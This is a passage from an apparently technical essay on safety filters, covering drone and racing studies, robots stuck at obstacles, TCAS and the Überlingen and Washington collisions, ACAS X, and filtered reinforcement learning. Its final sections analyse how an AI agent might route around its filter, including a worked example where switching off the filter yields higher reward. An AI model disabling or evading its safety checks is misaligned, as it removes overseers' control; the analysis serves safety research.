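Late intervention can cause *chattering*, a rapid alternation between the task policy and the filter. The task policy steers the system toward the edge of the safe set, the filter pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. The learning quadrotor did this near the floor. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, explain that chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, because the model engineers fit to a machine's measured behaviour may be wrong for rapid changes of command that the measurements did not include. Sudden large corrections carry the same risk.

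Their remedy modifies the predictive safety filter, which normally minimises only the change to the next action. The new version simulates the task policy for several steps and minimises the total correction over those steps, so it tends to intervene earlier. On a small drone, looking ten steps ahead reduced the average oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. An alternative is to penalise every rapid change of command, but this would also alter rapid commands that are safe. Hsu and colleagues describe another approach, which is to make the task policy aware of the filter. In one case, researchers added the safety value function to a learning agent's reward, and the filter then had to intervene less often.

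A filter that waits for the last moment also has no margin for error. Suppose the late filter's distance reading is a tenth of a second old. When the reading shows 40 m and the filter starts braking, the car is actually 38 m from the wall, and it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. If the reading is correct but the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. The early filter could correct for either error by braking slightly harder. A robust filter can allow for such errors, but only by intervening earlier.

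### A racing study with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested whether people prefer frequent small corrections to rare large ones. Participants used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit, and could try to overtake a slower car. Leaving the track or hitting the other car counted as a failure.

One group of 29 drivers had a switching filter, which handed full control to the fallback policy when the safety value V reached zero. Another group of 29 had the *human-centred filter*, which looks for the action u closest to the driver's own action that satisfies

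Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

Here Q(x, u) is the smallest future margin if the car takes action u now and avoids failure as well as possible afterwards. This is a barrier condition that needs no equations of motion, because a neural network learns Q by trial and error in the simulator. The team set γ to 0.7, so V may fall by at most 30% in one step. For the car coasting towards the wall at 20 m/s, with 30 steps a second, the rule would start to intervene when V falls to about 2.2 m, whereas the switching filter intervenes only when V reaches zero.

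Both filters used the same learned value function, so the comparison isolates how they intervene. A third group of 25 drivers had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes unassisted, then ten minutes in their group's condition, then another five unassisted. Before the middle session, all drivers heard that they might receive AI assistance, which controlled for a placebo effect.

The human-centred filter intervened for more of the driving time than the switching filter (30.3% compared with 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less. The average change was 0.184 with the human-centred filter and 0.305 with the switching filter, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. The drivers' ratings favoured the human-centred filter.

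| Outcome in the middle session | Human-centred vs switching filter | Human-centred vs no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often, not significant | Significantly less often |
| Collisions | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |
| Feeling of control | Significantly stronger | Weaker, not significant |
| Feeling of smoothness | Significantly stronger | Weaker, not significant |
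| Overall satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Lap time | Shorter, not significant | Shorter, not significant |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the human-centred filter improves safety without compromising the driver's control or comfort. The evidence for improved safety is strong, since failures were close to zero, but the evidence on control and comfort is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for both, and the groups were too small for a non-significant result to rule out a real difference. The drivers also felt no physical motion, so the study provides little evidence about comfort in a real car.

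The filter was not strictly minimal either, because it searched only among actions on a straight line between the driver's action and the fallback's. Searching all possible actions made it less safe because of errors in the learned Q. In a separate test with a computer driver, raising γ made the ride smoother but increased the average change to the driver's input, so the designer still had to choose between a smoother ride and smaller changes.

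In the final session, both groups that had used a filter became slower again, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not significant, but they suggest that some drivers had come to rely on the filter, much as the Snake agent did when it trained with a shield.

### Stuck behind an obstacle

A filter that chooses the nearest safe action at every instant can stop a robot from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot moves on a flat floor and can set its velocity directly. A round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 m has its centre 3 m north of the goal, and the robot approaches from due north. The task policy always drives the robot straight towards the goal, at a speed in m/s equal to the remaining distance in metres.

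When the robot touches the obstacle's northern edge, it is 4.5 m from the goal and the policy proposes 4.5 m/s due south. The filter allows any velocity with no southward component. Stopping changes the proposal by 4.5 m/s. Moving east at 1 m/s would be equally safe and would start moving the robot around the obstacle, but it changes the proposal by about 4.6 m/s. The filter chooses the smaller change and stops the robot. Since the policy keeps making the same proposal, the robot stays there.

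Control theorists call such a point an *undesired equilibrium*. This one is unstable, because a robot slightly to the east or west would slide around the obstacle and reach the goal. But suppose the task policy corrects east–west errors six times as strongly as north–south ones. Whenever the robot starts to slide to one side, the policy pulls it back to the northern edge, so it remains stuck. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) demonstrate this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, using the same obstacle and a related controller that combines the goal and the barrier in one quadratic program. In their example, even a robot that started well to one side of the obstacle got stuck.

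*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is general. For systems with two state variables, and under the paper's assumptions, a bounded obstacle always creates an odd number of undesired equilibria, and so at least one. All lie on the boundary of the safe set, and changing the barrier function or α does not move them. For one obstacle with a hollow in it, every task policy that would otherwise reach the goal has a stable undesired equilibrium. Filters can also make a system circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

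Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Reis and colleagues rotate the function that measures progress towards the goal when the robot is near the obstacle, so that the pull of the goal never points straight into it. In their simulations, the robot then reached the goal.
- *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) selects the parameters of the combined program so that the undesired equilibria disappear or lie close to the goal.
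- *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains the task policy together with the filter. With one round obstacle, the original policy left robots stuck from a whole region of starting points. After training, all the simulated robots reached the goal, and only an unstable equilibrium seemed to remain.
- *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a learned method that adjusts α as the robot moves, to reduce the time it is predicted to spend stuck. Since α does not move the equilibria, this presumably works by changing the robot's route.

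Another method relaxes the safety constraint when the robot gets stuck. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) warns that this may let the robot leave the safe set if it is stuck on the boundary, where a barrier filter's undesired equilibria lie. The first three remedies avoid this danger, but they either use information about the goal or retrain the task policy. Without information about the task, a filter cannot tell whether a robot is stuck or has reached its goal.

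### The robot that freezes

A robot can also get stuck because its filter assumes too much danger. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a crowded station, and its filter assumes that anyone might walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s. If the robot needs two seconds to pass between two people, each of them could walk 3 m in that time. The filter therefore blocks every gap narrower than 6 m, and in a crowd the robot does not move at all, although people would probably step aside. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

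The racing team faced the same difficulty, because a hostile opponent could always swerve into the driver's car, and a filter designed for the worst case would never permit overtaking. Oh and colleagues instead trained their filter against ordinary opponents and accepted that it could not guarantee that there would be no collisions. Hsu and colleagues describe adaptive filters that use observations of how people move to narrow the range of behaviour they allow for. These filters let the robot move more freely, but they usually cannot guarantee safety for all future time unless designers add further assumptions about people.

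A filter that chooses the nearest safe action can still be too cautious, because it chooses only among actions that the safe set allows. If the safe set contains only states in which the robot is at rest, the filter will never let the robot move, even if it makes the smallest permitted change to every action.

### A distance between actions

To make the smallest change, a filter needs a way to measure how far apart two actions are. For steering alone, the difference in angle is a natural measure, because small changes of angle usually have small effects on the car's path. Combining different controls requires a judgement about how much each one counts. The racing filter gave equal weight to steering, throttle and brake, but a filter that gave more weight to changes in steering would tend to brake more and steer less.

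Sentences and *tool calls*, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software, have no comparable measure. Adding "do not" to the front of "Take these tablets with alcohol" makes the advice safe, while rewording the whole sentence may leave it just as dangerous. The folder names "reports" and "reports_old" differ by four characters, but deleting the first instead of the second could destroy a year's work. The number of words or characters a filter changes is therefore a poor measure of how much it has interfered with what the user wanted.

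*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, replaces the distance with a list of possible interventions. These include issuing a warning, restricting the scope of an operation, asking for clarification, requesting approval and blocking the action. Each has an assigned penalty, and the preferred intervention is the one with the lowest penalty that prevents the harm. A request for approval can therefore be preferred to a block without measuring the distance between two commands. But somebody has to set the penalties, and they depend on the task. A request for approval takes a few seconds when the user is at the keyboard, but it can hold up the work all night if the user has gone to bed.

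## Aircraft collision avoidance: TCAS, the Überlingen collision and ACAS X

A ground collision avoidance system deals with fixed terrain, but another aircraft moves and has its own crew, its own instructions from air traffic control and perhaps its own safety system. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) as a last resort for when controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, work on such systems accelerated after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and a worldwide requirement to carry them took effect in 2003.

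### From radio query to avoidance manoeuvre

The FAA's booklet on TCAS II describes the following steps:

1. The unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, about once a second when they are close. Their transponders, which are radios that answer automatically, reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. It also estimates the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.
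3. When both times fall below a first threshold, it issues a *traffic advisory*. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft.
4. When both times fall below a shorter threshold, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb". To choose one, it predicts where a climb and a descent would each leave the aircraft.
5. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew receives an upward advisory and the other a downward one.

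Two aircraft that converge slowly can come very close while the estimated times are still long. TCAS therefore also uses fixed distance limits. For a resolution advisory at 30,000 ft, these are 1.1 nautical miles and 700 ft vertically.

Suppose two airliners are flying straight towards each other at about 30,000 ft, each at 450 knots (nautical miles per hour), with one 100 ft higher than the other. They close at 900 knots, or one nautical mile every four seconds. At this altitude, the traffic advisory comes 48 seconds before closest approach, when they are 12 nautical miles apart. The resolution advisory comes at 35 seconds, when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart.

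The lower aircraft's unit assumes that its pilot will react after five seconds and accelerate at 0.25 g until climbing or descending at 1,500 ft a minute. This would move the aircraft about 710 ft before closest approach. If the other aircraft stays level, a climb would end about 610 ft above it and a descent about 810 ft below it. Both exceed the required 600 ft, but TCAS avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude when it can, so it advises a descent. The lower unit's message then restricts the upper aircraft's unit to upward advisories. If both units select the same direction simultaneously, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

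The outcome also depends on what the upper crew does. In the table, any manoeuvre they make is assumed to have the same timing and rate as the lower crew's.

| What the upper crew does | Vertical separation |
|---|---|
| Climbs as advised | Reaches 600 ft after about 17 seconds |
| Stays level | Reaches 600 ft after about 27 seconds |
| Descends | Still 100 ft at closest approach |

Once the separation reaches 600 ft, TCAS weakens the advisory so that the aircraft do not stray further than necessary from their assigned altitudes. The FAA's safety studies estimate that TCAS reduces critical near-collisions by more than 90%, though they also predict that it will cause a few. The system relies on its own pilots to respond as expected, and on the other aircraft to report its altitude accurately and not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advisory.

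TCAS therefore has a monitor and a choice of fallback manoeuvres, but it intervenes only by announcing and displaying a manoeuvre to the pilots, who have to carry it out.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 ft near the German town of Überlingen, on paths that crossed at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened from flight recorders, radio traffic and radar.

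A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations with separate radio frequencies because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. A delayed Airbus approaching another airport took up much of his attention. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone lines were also off for most of the 12 minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose system had detected the conflict, tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

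| Seconds before collision | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft | Instructor in command orders a descent | |
| 36 | | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; the crew start descending | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the pilot complies |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledge it and soon descend faster | |
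| 22 | | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 13 | Does not notice the Boeing's report | | Crew report a TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb" | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

When the first climb advisory came, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, spoke up again at the second advisory, but nobody acted on it. The controller gave a second instruction and then told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. He saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

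The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the prescribed distance apart, but the BFU concludes that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. In comments published with the report, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the TCAS advisories also kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews followed them. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories might therefore have prevented the collision alone. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. When the Boeing crew obeyed the TCAS advisory to descend faster, they even brought the two aircraft closer in altitude.

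TCAS could reverse an advisory during an encounter, but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft to be told to climb after the reversal must already be more than 100 ft above the other. The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less. The two aircraft were descending together and never met the conditions.

The Tupolev crew's rules and training had also not made clear whether to follow TCAS or the controller. One passage in their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but another described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. Under international guidance, pilots were to use their best judgement. The crew had attended a TCAS course but had never practised with the system in a simulator. The BFU lists their descent against the advisory as an immediate cause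 of the accident, and the unclear rules as a systemic cause. It believes the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

Russia disputed part of this account, arguing that the crew could not have followed the climb advisory because they were already at 35,500 ft and the controller had told them about traffic above. But the recorders show that the crew began their descent in the same second as the first climb advisory, and the controller gave them the other aircraft's altitude only later. The argument does little to explain why they started to descend, although it may help explain why they continued.

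### Who has the final say

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller contradicts it. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, published on a website for pilots, reports that the international rules now give TCAS priority over controllers in this way. A further recommendation in 2004 allowed pilots to disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, but told them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The numbers in the earlier example support this distinction, because the other aircraft still has room to escape if a crew stays level, but a crew that goes the wrong way can cancel the other's manoeuvre.

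Controllers also need to know when to stop giving instructions. In the United States, once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not contradict that advisory. This rule works only if the controller hears the report. The Boeing crew reported 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended developing a link that automatically sends advisories to controllers.

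Engineers also changed the software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a 2004 proposal to revise the reversal logic after European observers found weaknesses when one aircraft did not follow its advisory. Version 7.1, whose standards appeared in 2008, can recognise when two aircraft are climbing or descending close together and reverse their advisories. It also replaced the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because the old one meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly and some had done the opposite. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that this version is now mandatory in European airspace.

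An advisory filter protects people only if everyone involved follows it. The safety theorem for filters assumes that the filter's output controls the machine, as it does when the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system takes over. At Überlingen, the crew received two conflicting instructions, one of them from TCAS, and had to choose between them within seconds.

Automatic execution would have removed that choice, but TCAS lacks some of the information it would need to be given complete control. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it can give wrong advice if an altitude report is wrong. Warnings about the ground and sudden wind changes take priority over its announcements. The BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but adds that during an encounter the pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS can provide.

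It is therefore sensible to let a pilot override an advisory because of a danger that TCAS cannot take into account, such as a mountain, but not because a controller disagrees about the same two aircraft. Guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation makes a crew that ignores an advisory responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but it does not give the crew the information they would need to do so safely.

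### ACAS X: choosing by expected cost

Experts wrote and adjusted much of the TCAS logic by hand. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes that logic as difficult to modify and poorly suited to new kinds of sensor. For ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, engineers instead specify how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable each outcome is, and a computer works out when to issue each advisory.

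The model is a Markov decision process, like those behind probabilistic shields. A collision has a very high cost, and each alert has a small one. The computer calculates the lowest expected future cost J(x) for every state x, using a recursion called *dynamic programming*:

J(x) = min over a of { c(x, a) + average over w of J(f(x, a, w)) }

Here a is the advisory, which may be no alert, c(x, a) is its immediate cost, and w represents unpredictable movements by either aircraft. The calculation works backwards from the closest approach, much as the reachability calculation worked backwards from the failure set, but it averages over disturbances and adds up costs.

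An example with invented numbers shows what this changes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. Another aircraft is approaching but has a 90% chance of turning away in the next five seconds. Alerting now would leave a 0.1% chance of collision. If the system waits and the other aircraft doesn't turn, alerting then would leave a 2% chance of collision.

| Choice | Overall collision risk | Average number of alerts | Expected cost |
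|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 0.1% | 1 | 0.011 |
| Wait, then alert if necessary | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.003 |

The system would wait, which doubles the collision risk but avoids nine out of ten alerts. If the cost assigned to an alert were only 0.001, the system would alert immediately. By setting these costs, the designers decide how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer alerts.

Penalizing alerts serves a safety purpose. According to the FAA, prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s would have produced so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have lost confidence in them.

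The computer completes the calculation before any flight and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system cannot be certain which state to look up, because its sensors are noisy. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists this noise and variable pilot behaviour among the main difficulties of collision avoidance. ACAS X therefore maintains a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state the aircraft might be in, and averages the table's costs using those probabilities as weights.

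Suppose the system is unsure whether the other aircraft is slightly above or slightly below. If it is above, a descent has an expected cost of 0.02 and a climb 0.15. If it is below, a descent has an expected cost of 0.30 and a climb 0.01. With an 80% probability that it is above, the weighted average is 0.076 for a descent and 0.122 for a climb, so the system advises a descent. At 60%, the averages are 0.132 and 0.094, so it advises a climb. Although the other aircraft is still more likely to be above, a mistaken descent has twice the expected cost of a mistaken climb.

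ACAS X therefore has no worst-case guarantee and is not a least-restrictive filter. It can give no alert even though some movement of the other aircraft would make a collision unavoidable, if that movement is improbable enough. It can also alert while a later escape is still possible, if alerting early has a lower expected cost.

The averages depend on what the model assumes about pilots. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer explain that earlier versions of the optimisation assumed pilots respond to every alert in a fixed way, which can reduce safety when they don't. They extend the method to allow for uncertain responses. Such a model can account for a crew that reacts late or not at all, but the quality of its advice depends on how accurately it estimates how often that happens.

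*ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts high-performance computing centre MGHPCC, reports that the system improves safety and produces far fewer nuisance alerts, and mentions billions of simulated flight hours. Simulation can cover many more encounters than flight tests, but it relies on assumptions about pilots that only service experience can check. The ACAS X family includes Xa for airliners, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters. In January 2026, US accident investigators described the helicopter version as still under development.

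### What formal verification adds

Advice that performs well on average can still be unsafe in some encounters, so researchers have also tried to prove when it is safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, identifies positions and speeds from which an advisory is safe under precise assumptions, with a proof checked by computer. It also reports cases in which the advice of the ACAS X version they examined conflicted with these conditions.

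The earlier example gives a simple condition of this kind. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, one stays level, and the other must gain 100 ft. If the pilot of the second aircraft reacts after five seconds and climbs at 1,500 ft a minute, the advisory must come at least 10.6 seconds before closest approach. But if the first aircraft may also climb at that rate, it can follow the second upwards, and an earlier advisory will not help.

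In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) note that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres. Their analysis treats the encounter as a game, as reachability analysis does, but uses symbolic proofs instead of a grid. They identify conditions under which an aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, for both single advisories and sequences of advisories. Engineers must still check that the ACAS X table recommends a suitable manoeuvre, and the crew must fly it.

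Another approach is to calculate the probability of failure directly from the model instead of estimating it from a sample of simulated encounters. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) describes a software framework built to do this because existing tools had shortcomings. The calculation can reveal rare failures that a simulation might miss, but the result still depends on the model's probabilities.

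Researchers have trained neural networks to replace ACAS Xu's lookup table, which takes up a lot of memory. A network may give bad advice at points that nobody has tested. Reluplex, a verification tool published in 2017, can check every input within a specified range. It proved several properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks and found inputs that violated others. It would be useful to prove that a network never treats a nearby aircraft straight ahead as harmless, but even that proof would cover only a single decision. Avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move.

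### Washington, 2025: below the altitude limit

TCAS also has an operational design domain. An advisory to descend could cause a crash near the ground, so TCAS stops issuing those advisories below 1,100 ft. Below about 1,000 ft, it stops issuing all resolution advisories but can still issue traffic advisories.

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident partly to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the helicopter was above the published altitude for its route and that its crew believed they had the jet in sight. They had missed part of an instruction to pass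 behind the jet because a radio transmission was blocked.

The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but it issued no resolution advisory because of the altitude limits. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. FAA guidance adopted by the airline also prohibited the jet's crew from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone, according to an NTSB presentation on the accident (2026). At that height, safety therefore depended on the controller, the design of the helicopter route and what the pilots could see.

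The helicopter and the jet could collide without any malfunction in TCAS, because its protection against such encounters ended above the altitude at which they met. Removing that limit would not be a simple fix, because the limit prevents a different kind of accident and airliners must fly low to land. But a safety system can sometimes cover more situations if another vehicle also helps avoid collisions. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports a simulation in which the helicopter carried a developmental version of ACAS Xr. The risk of a near-collision fell by more than half, with no change to the altitude limits on the jet's TCAS.

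## Is a filtered controller a long-horizon optimizer?

An aircraft's collision avoidance system predicts collisions but does not choose the destination. If the same separation works for AI agents, engineers could enable a short-horizon agent to anticipate failures without making it pursue distant goals. Whether this works depends mainly on how they train the task policy.

### A short-sighted controller behind a filter

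Suppose the controller of a mining robot always chooses the option with the highest immediate reward, measured in units of ore. It has three options:

- **Stay** and dig where it is, for 1 unit per step.
- **Move** to a richer seam, which yields nothing now and 3 units per step afterwards.
- **Grab** a pillar of ore that holds up the roof. This yields 5 units now and nothing afterwards, and the roof falls in three steps later.

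Without a filter, the controller grabs the pillar. A filter whose failure set is a collapsed roof blocks the grab, because nothing the robot does afterwards could save the roof, and makes the robot dig where it is instead. The filter would also let the robot move, but the controller never proposes moving. Even if the controller had to choose from a list of safe options, it would dig where it is, because that gives a reward of 1 now and moving gives 0.

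Over a longer period, this is a poor choice. If each step's delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth (a discount factor of 0.9), staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while moving is worth 27. Both are safe, so the filter allows either. It makes the controller avoid future failures without making it pursue distant rewards.

A far-sighted controller without a filter would instead move, and it would leave the pillar alone only because 5 units of ore is less than 27. If the pillar held 30 units, the controller would take them and bring down the roof. The filter blocks taking the pillar's ore, however much there is.

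### Learning inside the filtered environment

A controller that learns can discover the richer seam for itself. Hsu and colleagues express the separation between safety and performance as an equality between two problems. Let J(x, π) be the cost of performing the task with policy π from state x, and let φ be a least-restrictive filter. Then

min over safe π of J(x, π) = min over all π_task of J(x, φ ∘ π_task)

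where φ ∘ π_task means the task policy with every action passed through the filter. On the left, the designer searches only among policies that never fail. On the right, the designer searches among all policies and leaves safety to the filter. The best result is the same.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a version of this for agents that learn by trial and error. Apart from some technical conditions, they assume the following:

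- The maximal safe set is not empty, and every training run starts inside it.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the probabilities that govern the environment change over time.
- A least-restrictive filter exists, and it does not change over time either.

The theorem shows that the agent never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. It also shows that, as with shields, an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind converges in the filtered one. Finally, if a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then that policy, run through the same filter, is also within ε of the best policy that never fails.

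The last part follows from the equation for the best value V in the filtered environment:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · average of V(s′) }

Here s is the present state, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the state that follows the filtered action φ(s, a). The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the possible values of φ(s, a) in each state are exactly the safe actions. An agent restricted to safe actions therefore has the same equation. The equation has only one solution, so the filtered agent and the restricted agent have the same optimal values.

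"Never fails" here means that the probability of failure is exactly zero. This condition avoids the conflict that Heck and colleagues found for shields that tolerate some risk, but it is hard to meet. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, however rarely, there may be no state from which a drone is certain to stay safe, and the theorem then does not apply. The requirement that the filter be least-restrictive is also hard to meet. If the mining robot's filter cannot confirm that the roof over the richer seam is sound, it will block the move, and training cannot raise the robot's total above 10.

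The theorem holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1, and the "best" policy is the best one for the factor the designer chose. With a factor of γ, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and moving is worth 3γ/(1 − γ), so moving is better whenever γ is above one third. A robot that learns with a factor of 0.9 will move to the richer seam. Its policy and filter together are then a long-horizon optimizer under a constraint. The filter limits what the policy can do, but it does not shorten the policy's horizon. If acquiring money or computing power helps such an agent earn reward, the filter will permit it unless it leads to something in the failure set.

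### The driving experiments

Oh, Nguyen and their co-authors tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In the *Goal* task, a car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the *Circle* task, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. The task policies learned with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for about 37% of its value.

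The team trained two neural networks, a fallback policy and a safety value function, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter relied on the value function's estimate of whether a state was safe. The rollout-based filter used model predictive shielding and required the simulated car to nearly stop within 100 steps.

The team compared these with two methods that had no filter. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, set up so that a violation ended the run. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep violations, on average, below a set limit. The team trained each method five times from different random starting points.

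| Method | Violations in training, Goal | Violations in training, Circle | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | None | About equal to SAC on Goal, highest on Circle |
| Value-based filter | Some | Some | About equal to SAC on both |
| SAC | More | Most | As above |
| CPO | Most | More | Low after equal training; similar to SAC after much longer training |

Errors in the value-based filter's network let some violations through, because it had no simulated stop to catch them.

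These counts cover only the training of the task policies. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 for a task policy on *Goal* and 150,000 on *Circle*, and it presumably crashed many times while learning. Crashes do no harm in a simulator, and one filter can serve many task policies, but a team without a simulator would wreck real cars training a filter this way.

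Neither filter was least-restrictive, so the experiments do not test the theorem directly. They show that imperfect filters need not reduce performance, at least on two fairly simple tasks. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent will learn. The rollout-based filter sped up learning on *Circle*, where unfiltered cars that drove faster tended to hit the wall, but interventions slowed learning for the quadrotor trained with a filter.

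### What the policy does not learn

If the controller proposes a fatal action in the filtered environment, it gets the same reward and reaches the same next state as if it had proposed the corrected action itself. The same is true with a shield that adds no penalty.

Suppose the mining robot's richer seam also has a pillar, and the filter replaces any attempt to grab the pillar with ordinary digging. One policy moves to the seam and digs, while another moves there and tries to grab the pillar at every step. Both earn 3 units per step at the seam and have a value of 27. Both are therefore optimal in the filtered environment, but the second would bring down the roof if someone removed the filter.

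The tie arises because the correction happens to be the best safe action. At the first seam, a blocked grab makes the robot dig there for one more step before it can move, which lowers the total from 27 to 25.3. Training would therefore discourage the grab at that seam, but only because it wastes time, and the policy wouldn't learn anything about roofs in either case.

A penalty for each correction breaks the tie. In theory any positive penalty is enough, because an optimal policy would then never propose an action that the filter has to correct. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested how well this works by training policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, with position limits slightly tighter than the figure itself. The score measured how closely the drone followed the path, up to a maximum of 250. Policies trained with the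 filter received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The team then measured every policy's average score with and without the filter.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
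| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Policies trained with the filter and a weak penalty could hardly follow the path without the filter. They depended on it for the task as well as for safety, perhaps because they had no experience of the states it kept them out of. Heavier penalties restored the average score, although results varied widely with a weight of 10. Even the policies with the heaviest penalty broke the limits when they flew unfiltered. The comparison shows that a small penalty may fail in practice even though it works in theory, but it does not include filtered training without any penalty, where exact ties can arise. The Snake agent trained with a shield depended on it in the same way, but less.

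Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place after training, and more recent work is designed to keep it. The task policy in *FAITH* (2026) has no safety term in its reward, and a separate policy learns to avoid failure. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies robots that compete against opponents, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides by that filter. Relying on the filter after training is reasonable for a robot whose filter is always running, but riskier for an AI agent that might find a way around its filter, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the filter blocked.

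A long horizon can also make it optimal for a policy to remove the filter. Suppose the pillar at the first seam holds 40 units, and the robot can spend one step switching off its filter. With a discount factor of 0.9, switching it off and then grabbing the pillar is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, more than the 27 for moving. A controller that maximizes only its next reward would not do this, because switching off the filter brings no immediate reward. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the filter never changes. A designer can add "the filter is off" to the failure set, but the filter must then detect every action that could lead to it.

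### Is the fallback policy an agent?

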